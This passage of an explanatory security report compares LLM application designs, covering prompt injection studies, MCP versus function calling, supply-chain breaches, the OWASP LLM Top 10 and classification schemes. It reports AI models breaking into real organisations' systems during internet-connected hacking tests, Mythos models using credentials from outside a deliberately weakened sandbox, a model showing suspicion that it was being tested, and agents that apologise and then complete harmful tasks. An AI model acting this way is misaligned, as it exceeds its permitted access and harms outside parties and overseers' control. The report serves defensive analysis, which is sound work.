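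Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, told Nolan it was "one of thousands of companies" affected (*Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, and it published samples, but Nolan couldn't establish how the group had obtained them. According to OWASP, Meta paused its work with the company.

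In June, Mercor (2026) announced that it had completed its investigation. It said that the sensitive information of only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts was affected, and that no employee data was affected. The company did not say how many experts this was, and it has an obvious interest in the number seeming small. Even 0.1% of five million would be 5,000 people.

PyPI recommends a dependency cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version published in, say, the last three days. LiteLLM's victims installed a new version too soon, and a three-day cooldown would have blocked both malicious releases, which were available for only a few hours. Flowise's operators updated too late, but they had more than six months to do it, so a three-day delay would hardly have affected them. Three days is too long to wait when attackers exploit a flaw on the day it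 is announced, so the shop still needs a way to install urgent security fixes immediately.

### Test environments connected to the internet

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The models were doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the participant breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment.

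The models were carrying out a hacking task in an environment that should have been sealed off but was connected to the internet. No outsider had planted an instruction. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the models had been told they had no internet access.

Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. It did the review after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The review included runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access but may not have done so, so the rate isn't the chance that a connected model will attack an outsider. The rate also can't be applied to the shop's refund agent, because nobody has asked that agent to break into systems.

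Meta confirmed in August that it had also had an incident involving Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular described the cases at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and wouldn't tell Martin whether other clients were affected. Anthropic attributed its case to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In November, Irregular's chief executive said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that the company corrected this the same day (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*). The quick fix is only partly reassuring, since Anthropic needed a large retrospective review to find out what had already happened.

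### Controls, old and new

Most controls for these failures are ordinary security practices that many companies already use for their other software. Most of these controls take some extra work to apply to agents.

| Control | Ordinary practice | What agents add |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of servers, accounts and software libraries | Which agents can call which others, and whose text each one reads |
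| Separate identities | One account for each program | The asking user's identity in every request, and limits for each task |
| Short-lived credentials | Keys that expire within minutes or hours | Very little |
| Closed network defaults | No public access to internal servers, and a list of permitted outside addresses | Exceptions for agents that have to browse the web |
| Patching | Prompt security fixes, with pinned versions and a short delay for other updates | More new software with frequent flaws |
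| Configuration tests | Automatic checks of permissions and network settings | Tests of whether one agent can use another to get around its limits |

A small company can't do all of this at once, but *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) offers a way to choose where to begin. Nagaraja and Bahsi modelled a healthcare assistant and drew the paths by which an attacker could manipulate medical guidance, leak patient records or cut off access to the system. Each path separates the preconditions, such as a stolen login, from the attacks they make possible, such as a prompt injection. They scored how easy each step was and found that conventional hacking, attacks on the model and prompt attacks often passed through the same few points. The scores depend partly on their own assumptions, since many attacks on LLMs are missing from the public vulnerability records they used.

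In the shop's system, a flaw in the orchestration server, a stolen password or an instruction in an email could each lead to a false refund, and in each case the refund would require the key to the payment service. If the payment service itself enforces the daily refund limit and the rule that refunds go to the original card, both apply in all three cases.

The shop should probably give each agent its own account next, because all its agents currently share one set of credentials. If malicious code stole these, the shop would have to replace them everywhere at once, and the attacker could reach everything until it did. With separate accounts, the attacker would get only the access of the agents whose credentials were on the affected machine. The work is more tedious than difficult, since somebody has to find out what each agent needs and fix whatever stops working.

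Short-lived credentials would have helped LiteLLM, whose attackers used a stolen PyPI publishing token. Tokens of this kind can stay valid long after they are stolen. LiteLLM has since adopted a PyPI system that issues a short-lived token for each release. Expiry protects less against a malicious agent that is still running, as in the Vertex AI demonstration, because the agent can request new credentials when the old ones expire.

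A list of permitted outside addresses can keep stolen data from leaving a server even after an attacker has got in. The malicious code in LiteLLM sent stolen data to an address with "litellm" in the name, which an employee might easily have overlooked in a log. A server allowed to contact only the shop's model supplier, payment service, mail provider and couriers would have blocked the transfer. An agent that searches the web is harder to restrict this way, so the shop could run it on a separate machine with no access to customer data.

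Configuration tests check the settings in force, which can differ from the ones people think they chose. Before each security test, for example, a small program inside the sealed environment could try to contact an outside address and cancel the test if it got through. OWASP similarly recommends checking whether an agent can move from one project or data store into others. The shop could log in as a clerk every night, have the assistant request payroll data, and alert an employee if the database returned any. To catch the kind of failure AppOmni found, the shop would also have to plant a harmless instruction in a test ticket and see which other agents responded. That test is less dependable than the payroll check, because a model may follow the instruction one night and not the next.

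## What comparisons between architectures have measured

The failures at Flowise, ServiceNow and LiteLLM don't show how much of an application's risk comes from its design, because those systems also differed in their models, users and attackers. A controlled comparison keeps the model fixed and changes only the software around it. At the shop, this would mean running one model in the chatbot, the order plug-in and the refund agent, and sending all three the same hostile text.

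Researchers have compared a model on its own with the same model in a web agent. They have also compared two ways of connecting a model to its tools.

### GPT-4o on its own and inside a web agent

In *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025), Fan Chiang, Lee and colleagues started with GPT-4o alone and added the parts of a web agent step by step. They used OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, and gave each version the same ten harmful requests three times. The versions with a browser worked on imitations of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn. The requests came from the user, so the experiment tested refusals, not resistance to indirect prompt injection.

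They suspected three features of the agent:

- The software puts the user's goal in the system prompt, often after a model has paraphrased it.
- The model has to choose from a fixed list of actions, usually one step at a time.
- The context fills up with earlier actions and the contents of web pages, which they call the event stream.

A run counted as a clear refusal only if the model refused and the run ended there. Sometimes the agent apologised that it couldn't help and then did the task anyway.

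| Version | Clear refusals (of 30 runs) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 |
| Goal also in the system prompt | 28 |
| The same, with the model planning all actions at once | 25 |
| The same, with the model choosing one action at a time | 22 |
| Full agent, with the event stream | 16 |
| Full agent without paraphrasing | 20 |
| Full agent on real websites | 3 |

The full agent completed the harmful task in 10 of its 30 runs on the imitation sites, while the model alone never produced a harmful plan.

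The features' effects depend on each other, so a developer can't simply add them up. When Fan Chiang and colleagues gave the model a list of actions but left the goal in the user's message, it still refused every time. The list reduced refusals only when the goal was also in the system prompt. They suggest this is because safety training rarely includes user requests in the system prompt. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o treated the goal as an instruction from the developer. Keeping the goal in the user's message might therefore help, but they don't report testing this in an agent with the event stream.

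The experiment was small, with ten requests run three times each. The drop from 30 refusals to 28 could come from a single request. The full agent's 14 failures to refuse must involve at least five different requests, so the overall gap is harder to explain by chance than the effect of any one feature.

On real websites, the agent clearly refused only 3 times but completed the harmful task just once. Fan Chiang and colleagues think the more complicated pages made the tasks harder to complete. GPT-4o's difficulty with these pages therefore provided some protection, which would be lost with a newer model that had the same tendency to comply.

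### Why two studies of tool interfaces disagree

With function calling, the application describes and runs the tools, while with MCP separate servers do both. *Bridging AI and Software Security* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks succeeded more often with function calling. But *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) found that attacks succeeded twice as often with MCP.

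| | Gasmi and colleagues | Maloyan and Namiot |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 3,250 | 847 |
| Models | Seven, including o1, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B |
| Baseline without MCP | Default function calling on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds | Direct calls to the same tools, with the same hostile text and similar delays |
| Attacks | Prompt injection, altered tool arguments, intercepted messages, added tools, overload | Planted instructions, manipulated tool results, attacks across servers, misuse of the host's model |
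| Success without MCP | 73.5% | 26.4% |
| Success with MCP | 62.59% | 52.8% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attacks. Gasmi and colleagues tested text attacks, which try to mislead the model, and software attacks, which change something around it. For example, an attacker who intercepts a request might raise the amount of a bank transfer or add a tool of their own. With function calling, the tool descriptions travel in that request, so the attacker only has to intercept it, whereas with MCP the attacker has to get into the server that runs the tools.

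Software attacks succeeded 87.98% of the time with function calling and 57% with MCP. For text attacks the order was reversed, at 59% and 68.28%. The overall figures are almost exactly the plain averages of the two groups:

(59 + 87.98) / 2 = 73.49

(68.28 + 57) / 2 = 62.64

The overall result therefore seems to depend on giving both groups equal weight. If a share w of the attacks on an application are text attacks, the two interfaces have the same success rate when

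59w + 87.98(1 − w) = 68.28w + 57(1 − w),

which gives w ≈ 0.77. Above 77%, MCP does worse. Most of the shop's likely attackers can write an email or a review but can't intercept its traffic, so its share is probably above that. Maloyan and Namiot's attacks all come from hostile content or a malicious server, and their result agrees with Gasmi and colleagues' result for text attacks.

The two studies still differ in how much worse MCP does with text. The gap is about 9 percentage points for Gasmi and colleagues, whereas Maloyan and Namiot's separate comparisons give 17 to 42:

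| Attack | Without MCP | With MCP | Increase in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in a document or record | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| Attack from one server through another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |

Maloyan and Namiot summarise these results as an increase of 23% to 41%. That range excludes the smallest of the three increases if it is in percentage points, and all three if it is relative. They also compared their results with published benchmarks and found that MCP added only 7 to 15 points, though the published figures came from other researchers' setups.

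It is also unclear why MCP should matter so much for an ordinary tool result. The model receives only the text that the host puts in its context, so the same text in the same position should have the same effect whether or not it came through MCP. The difference may come from how the host labels and arranges the text, which neither study tested separately. In the earlier tests of MCP hosts, GPT-4o's behaviour depended heavily on the system prompt, so labelling and arrangement could also have a large effect.

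MCP does add one new route for attacks. Through a feature called sampling, a server can request text from the host's model and label its own words as a user's message. Maloyan and Namiot checked three hosts (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue), and none of them showed the user that such a message came from a server. Attacks through sampling succeeded 67.2% of the time, but function calling has no equivalent feature to provide a baseline for that rate. An application that doesn't need sampling could turn it off.

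Gasmi and colleagues report inconsistent success rates for single attacks. The rates are 56% with function calling and 60% with MCP in one part of the paper, but 45.3% and 38.7% in another, which reverses the order.

They also report that chains of five attacks succeeded 91% to 96% of the time. By their definition, each step works only if the one before it did, so a chain's success rate is the product of the rates for its steps and can't exceed the rate for the first step. Yet on Microsoft's cloud, success with function calling rose from 35% for one step to 95% for five. One possible explanation is that they counted a chain as successful if any step worked. Five independent attempts at 35% would then succeed

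1 − 0.65^5 ≈ 88%

of the time. In that case, the high figures would show the advantage of having several attempts, not an ability to defeat five defences in a row.

Neither study gives the shop a good security reason to choose one interface over the other. Gasmi and colleagues deliberately used default settings, and many of their software attacks would fail if ordinary code checked the arguments of each call. Attack success rates also varied by model, from 65.56% for Claude Haiku to 75% for Claude 3.5, a gap almost as large as the one between the interfaces. Suppliers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages are out of date. An attacker still needs different access in each design to change a tool description, whichever model the application uses.

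### How much isolation changes the result

Maloyan and Namiot also kept the protocol fixed and changed how freely information could pass from one server to another:

| Rule for information between servers | Attack success across servers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking all data transfers between servers cut attack success by 53 points, more than any difference between using MCP and not using it. It also stopped the agent from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete, such as reading a configuration file through one server and then querying a database through another. Telling the model in the system prompt not to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced attack success only to 47.2%.

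With one compromised server, the attack success rate also rose from 47.8% when that server was the only one to 78.3% when there were five. This fits the earlier count of paths between plug-ins, since each additional server gives the compromised one another target.

Maloyan and Namiot propose AttestMCP, an extension to MCP in which servers prove their identity, sign their messages and need the user's approval before data moves between them. They report that it cut overall attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%. Their 8.7% rate for attacks across servers matches the rule that blocks all transfers, not the one that requires approval, so the shop shouldn't expect both that rate and 87.4% of tasks completed. They acknowledge that the results don't account for approval fatigue.

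### Newer models in chat, coding and computer use

Evidence on current models comes largely from their developers, who choose the tests and report the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on September 22, describes the model's resistance to prompt injection as similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it reports. Anthropic adds that in some cases the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

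The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model, differ more clearly by surface (the kind of environment the model works in). According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), in coding and computer use Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against attackers who adapted to it. On a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use. One reason may be that software can label a tool result as outside content but can't easily label each part of a screenshot.

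Anthropic also tested how often Haiku 5.5 refuses harmful requests from its own user, which is what Fan Chiang and colleagues measured:

| Surface | Haiku 5.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, harmless responses to harmful requests | 99.71% | not given |
| Coding, refusals of malicious requests | 84.3% | 66.6% |
| Computer use, refusals of malicious requests | 82.6% | 58.9% |

This resembles the gap between GPT-4o alone and GPT-4o in an agent, but the tests used different requests on each surface, so the surface may not have caused the difference. For example, a request for a monitoring program can be harder to judge than a request for help with violence. Still, the figures show that developers shouldn't use a model's chat score to predict how it will behave when it operates a computer.

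Resistance to injection and refusal of malicious user requests do not always improve together. Opus 5.5 resisted injection at least as well as Opus 5, but in the agent tests it refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. The shop's refund agent mainly needs resistance to injection, because its instructions come from the shop and the hostile text comes from outsiders. A company that offers a general web agent to the public also needs the model to refuse malicious requests from users.

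Most of these tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, so the products may do better than the models did.

Results can also differ greatly between models in the same environment. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping from it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

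This test didn't measure prompt injection, and its rates are weak evidence about a properly built sandbox. Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Still, a thirteenfold difference between models in the same environment is larger than most differences between architectures, so old comparisons of architectures may not hold for new models.

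### What OWASP's incident data add

Controlled tests measure how often attempted attacks succeed, but not how often people attempt them or what harm follows. Incident records could help measure both. On August 3, OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM applications, the first to use such records in the ranking.

The OWASP project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who co-founded the project, told ReversingLabs that 6,639 of them (86%) had enough detail for automated classifiers to sort them by risk. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on these data and three quarters on a vote by practitioners, because it didn't think one unusual year of imperfect data should override the judgment of hundreds of people.

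Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) lists the entries by their official numbers:

| Rank in 2026 | Risk | Rank in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage |
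| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

Prompt injection came first in the vote but wouldn't have made the top ten on incidents alone. The published weights don't fully explain how it stayed first. If OWASP had averaged the ranks, prompt injection would have scored at best

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5,

and a risk that came second in both the vote and the data would have beaten it with a score of 2. OWASP must have combined something other than ranks, or prompt injection's place rests partly on judgment. Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the low count as the main reason it stayed at the top.

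OWASP calls that explanation the defence effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Both claims can be true if the defences mostly limit what a model can do after a successful injection, because few people report an injection that achieved nothing.

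A simpler explanation is that practitioners overrate prompt injection. It is the oldest and best-known attack on LLMs, and researchers publish impressive demonstrations of it, such as EchoLeak, even when no customer was harmed. A low count is equally consistent with both explanations, so it can't be used to choose between them.

Comparing applications with strong and weak defences would help. If OWASP is right, attackers should do much more damage to the weak ones, such as the thousands of small websites whose chatbots accept forged messages. But the owners of these websites may never notice or report an attack, so researchers would have to monitor the websites directly.

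The way people classify incidents may also lower the count for prompt injection. If an email makes an assistant reveal a customer's address, prompt injection is the cause and disclosure is the result. A classifier that files the case under disclosure leaves it out of the prompt injection count, even though the attack succeeded.

Misinformation shows the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record. Invicti attributes this to the growing number of programs that act on a model's output. For example, a coding assistant might report a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer might then spend three hours looking for it. The choice of databases may also contribute, since a database of AI harms will include many cases of false output, while a vulnerability database mostly contains software flaws.

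Excessive agency ranked about the same in the vote and in the incident data, which is the best evidence in the list that connecting a model to tools increases the harm. OWASP (2026) quotes Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, as saying that this shows companies where to start. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubts the high ranking, because an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own faults. That may justify giving a maintenance agent broad access to a test system, but the shop's refund agent doesn't need to repair anything.

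Excessive agency may also have risen because companies now run more agents, even if each agent is no more dangerous than before. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. To compare designs, OWASP would need to know how many applications of each kind are in use. Suppose 60,000 chatbots had 600 incidents in a year and 6,000 agents had 300. Chatbots would have twice as many incidents, but their rate per application would be 1%, compared with 5% for agents.

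## Other ways to classify LLM applications, and where the four categories overlap

Comparing incident rates for chatbots and agents requires deciding which applications are agents. OWASP's four categories don't settle this for many current products because each category is based on a different property, so one product can fit several. "Prompt-centric" describes how the developer prepares the model's input, and "plug-in" describes a connection between a model and other software. "Agent" depends on who chooses the next step, and "complex" depends on how many parts the application has.

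Three of these criteria are separate yes-or-no questions: whether the model is connected to other software, whether it chooses its own steps, and whether the application has several models or agents. The answers can combine in eight ways, but there are only four categories, each adding a yes to the one before. Some designs don't fit this progression. For example, one model might extract the amounts from invoices and a second model might check them, while ordinary code passes the work along in a fixed sequence. This counts as a complex system, as does a group of agents that give one another tasks, but an instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the fixed sequence.

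### Three products that fit several categories

| Product | Prompt-centric | Plug-in | Agent | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product with web search | Answers a question from its fixed prompt | Calls a search tool | Searches, reads and searches again until it can answer | Picks one of several models for each question |
| Coding agent | Explains a function the user pasted in | Runs inside a code editor | Edits files and runs tests until they pass | Gives parts of the job to subagents |
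| Office copilot | Drafts a paragraph | Adds a model to a word processor | Carries out a plan of several steps | Combines a model, several programs and the company's files |

The entries in the last column are normal features of these products. Weber (2026) notes in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that a chat product may have several models and a router that selects one for each message. The coding agents of four major providers all use a loop that delegates work to subagents.

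The right category can therefore change from one request to the next in the same window. A company could apply every category that fits, but most large products would then get all four. If it picks just one, the choice may depend on something unimportant. The company might file a coding agent under plug-ins because employees install it in their editor, then review the supplier and the permissions but never examine the agent's loop.

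### Sorting by form

Weber asks whether labels such as "copilot" and "agent" describe real differences in design. She surveys 22 research and commercial systems and describes seven forms along four dimensions. She uses "agent" for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, so even a simple chatbot contains an agent by her definition.

| Form | Architecture | When the user can intervene | Agent calls per task | Tools |
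|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM chat | One general-purpose agent | After each answer | One | Few |
| Custom agent | One agent with a narrow job | After each answer | One | At most one |
| RAG | One agent with a narrow job | After each answer | One | None |
| Agentic RAG | Not determined | After each answer | Not determined | Retrieval tools |
| AI-enhanced workflow | A fixed process | At optional checkpoints | Fixed | Fixed |
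| Copilot | A router that picks a specialised worker | After each action | Two | Functions of the host program |
| Coding agent | A loop with subagents | Only at the end | No limit | Extensive |

The invoice system fits here as an AI-enhanced workflow. The second dimension is also useful for security because it shows whether a person can stop a mistake before another follows.

According to Weber, vendors use "copilot" fairly consistently, and their recent move to "agent" reflects a change in design. A copilot selects one step at a time for the user to confirm, while an agent plans and executes several steps and shows the user only the outcome. Buyers still can't rely on the word "agent", because a "custom agent" is little more than a saved prompt and would be a prompt-centric application in OWASP's terms.

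The evidence for a standard copilot design is also thin. Of the nine copilot entries she compares, she found the router design stated in the sources for four, inferred it for two, found no statement about it for two, and found a different design in one. She worked alone, mostly from vendors' descriptions, and doesn't claim that the forms are mutually exclusive or that the sample is representative.

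When systems are nested, she suggests classifying them by what the user interacts with and recording the rest as a property of the inner parts. That suits her aim of helping newcomers, but it could mislead a security team. For example, one copilot in the survey, which helps manufacturers choose equipment, looks from the outside like a router with workers. Inside, another model call checks the selection, and the user is consulted only if that check fails.

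### Sorting by input and by component

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 papers on attacks and defences and divides running systems into three use cases. In a chat-bot, the user is "in full control" of what the model receives. In an integrated application, other software turns the user's input into a prompt. An agent reasons, makes decisions and acts.

Control of the input is a good criterion because it separates direct from indirect prompt injection. But few chat products still qualify as chat-bots under Moia and colleagues' definitions, which allow a chat-bot to query a database but not to use tools or the internet. Web search alone disqualifies a product. They also describe an attack in which a user copies text from a malicious website into a chat-bot without noticing the hidden instructions, so the user controls the input but doesn't know what it contains.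 Copilots are hard to classify too, since Moia and colleagues list them as an example of integrated applications but list Microsoft Copilot as an example of agents.

The more useful part of the scheme is a list of seven design choices that vary within each use case:

- where the training data came from
- where the system runs
- whose software libraries it uses
- whether users share the model
- how prompts reach it
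- which resources it can access
- whether it keeps learning from use

In their worked examples, an attack that makes the system run malicious code scores 7.1 out of 10 for severity in both an integrated application and an agent. Both can execute code, which matters more for this attack than the name of the use case.

The Singapore Government's *Abstract Architecture for LLM Application* assigns security controls to eight components, such as the vector store, the user interface and the part that handles retrieval and agents, instead of to application categories. A team applies the controls for each component its product has, even if the product fits several categories. However, a list of components can obscure the paths between them, such as the one from an email to a payment.

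*LIDL* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) divides applications into direct calls to a model, RAG and agents, but sorts their software faults by whether they concern prompts, the interface to the model, tools or system management. In one of its 146 cases, a user asked an agent system what it could do, and it started a web search. The fix was to add a prompt describing the system's abilities, and knowing that the application was an agent wouldn't have helped anyone find the fault.

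### Sorting by responsibility and autonomy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers two schemes. One, the *AI Security Scoping Matrix*, has five scopes based on how much of the model and its data a company owns. Scope 1 is using a public chat product, and Scope 5 is training a model from scratch. A company that buys an office copilot is in Scope 2 and mainly has to assess the vendor. A company that builds its own assistant on a rented model is in Scope 3 and needs its own threat model, a list of what could go wrong and who could cause it. All four of the shop's designs belong in Scope 3, so the matrix doesn't distinguish a chatbot that recites the return policy from an agent that issues refunds.

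In November 2025, AWS added a matrix for agents. AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* distinguishes agency, meaning what a system is permitted to do, from autonomy, meaning how far it can decide and act without a person. AWS illustrates its four scopes with a program that arranges meetings:

- Scope 1, no agency: the program finds free times, and a person books the meeting.
- Scope 2, prescribed agency: it proposes a meeting and books it once a person approves.
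- Scope 3, supervised agency: a person asks for a meeting, and the program books it without further approval.
- Scope 4, full agency: it finds in the summary of one meeting that the participants agreed to hold another, and books that without a request.

AWS points out that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. But its scopes increase both together, from none to full, so an agent with wide powers that needs approval for every action has no obvious place among them. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposed adding more dimensions less than a month later.

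NIST plans to set specific controls for different types of use. Its *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, made by tailoring a general baseline. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* proposes five overlays, for LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. DHInsights gives enterprise copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents. Copilots and coding assistants would therefore share an overlay, although they differ in architecture, user control and tools in Weber's scheme.

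None of the overlays is finished. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. On October 20, 2026, it changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the project's name to comply with an executive order. An organization that wants NIST's controls for an agent has to adapt the general baseline itself.

### Sorting by dangerous combination

Two other schemes classify applications by whether they combine certain abilities, regardless of type. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) uses "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that made EchoLeak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Chat products, coding agents and office copilots can each meet all three.

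Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea from data theft to harmful actions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes state or communicates externally

Changing state includes deleting a file or making a payment. An agent that needs all three properties should run under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

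Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces a diagram that overstates the rule's protection by labeling any combination of two properties "Safe". An agent that reads strangers' comments and can edit a public product page might have no access to anything private, but an attacker could still get it to publish a false recall notice. According to the text of the rule, it is meant only to avoid the worst consequences of prompt injection, and it doesn't cover mistakes that involve no attacker.

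### The refund agent under each scheme

| Scheme | Where the refund agent belongs | What the designer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's four categories | Agent | Prevent unauthorised actions |
| Weber | No exact match: an email starts it like a workflow, and it then runs in a loop like a coding agent | Nothing specific, since the scheme only describes |
| Moia and colleagues | Agent with access to tools and databases | Keep permissions minimal, isolate the software, log and monitor |
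| AWS, by ownership | Scope 3 | Write a threat model and filter data before it reaches the model |
| AWS, by autonomy | Scope 4, or perhaps Scope 3 | Monitor its behaviour, detect anomalies and keep a way to stop it |
| NIST | Single agent | Apply an overlay that doesn't exist yet |
| Willison | All three abilities | Break up the combination |
| Meta | All three properties | Remove one or add supervision |

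The agent could fall under Scope 3 or Scope 4 of the second AWS matrix. No employee starts the agent for each email, which suggests Scope 4. But Scope 3 also covers agents started by a workflow that people manage, and a support mailbox arguably qualifies.

A designer who settles on Scope 4 could also miss the most useful control, the shop's fixed daily refund limit. AWS's table of controls lists fixed limits on actions under Scope 1, while its Scope 4 column suggests boundaries that adjust themselves. The refund limit should stay fixed however autonomous the agent becomes. AWS probably means the controls to accumulate from one scope to the next. Elsewhere, it recommends deterministic controls outside the agent, which fits the refund limit.

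Willison's and Meta's schemes give the same result for the original agent but can give different results once the shop changes it. Suppose the shop stops the agent from writing its own emails and lets it choose among ten standard replies to the customer. An attacker can no longer use the agent to email out private data, so the lethal trifecta is essentially gone. Under Meta's rule, however, the agent still has all three properties because it reads customers' emails, uses the payment service and changes state by paying. Meta's rule is the better test for an agent that handles money, because a planted instruction could still cause a wrongful refund.

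The shop can't easily satisfy that rule, though, because its agent has to both read customers' emails and pay refunds. Requiring approval for every refund would satisfy it but cause approval fatigue. The shop could also split the work into two sessions, as some of the design patterns for agents do, so that the session that pays refunds never reads the emails.

None of the schemes includes the size of the possible loss. An agent that can refund 20 euros and one that can refund 5,000 get the same classification in every row of the table, even though this difference could matter more to the shop than anything the table covers.

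### When coarse categories help and when they mislead

Coarse categories are quick to apply. If a company has 300 LLM applications and a full security profile takes two hours for each, profiling them all takes 600 hours, or 15 weeks of one employee's time. Sorting the applications into four groups might take two days. A few would end up in the wrong group, but the company would have a list and could start by profiling the agents and complex systems.

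The categories also help with procurement. Buyers often can't find out how a product works inside, but they can ask whether the model chooses its own steps and write the answer into the contract. For a first threat model, a category can give even a team that has never built that kind of application a list of likely problems. Cisco, for example, recommends limits on the number of messages for chatbots and, for RAG applications, databases that permit only retrieval and restrict access by user.

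The main danger is false assurance when a product changes but its inventory entry doesn't. Weber notes that products sold as copilots have gained abilities that vendors now market as agents, and that GitHub Copilot gained an agent mode. A company that approved Copilot as an editor plug-in may now have an agent under the same name and contract.

Risk can also change within a category. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. In auto mode, Claude Code asks for approval less often. It is an agent either way, so its OWASP category stays the same, but in AWS's terms the new default moves it from Scope 2 towards Scope 3.

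Even rare changes add up. Suppose each of the 300 applications has a 2% chance per month of gaining a feature that puts it in a different category. After a year without a review, the expected number of applications that have changed category at least once is

300 × (1 − 0.98^12) ≈ 65.

The company could ask vendors to announce such features in advance, but a vendor may not think a new default setting is worth announcing. The inventory could also record what each application can read, change and send. Those entries would take longer to write and would go out of date too, but an employee who hears about a new feature could see which entry to correct.
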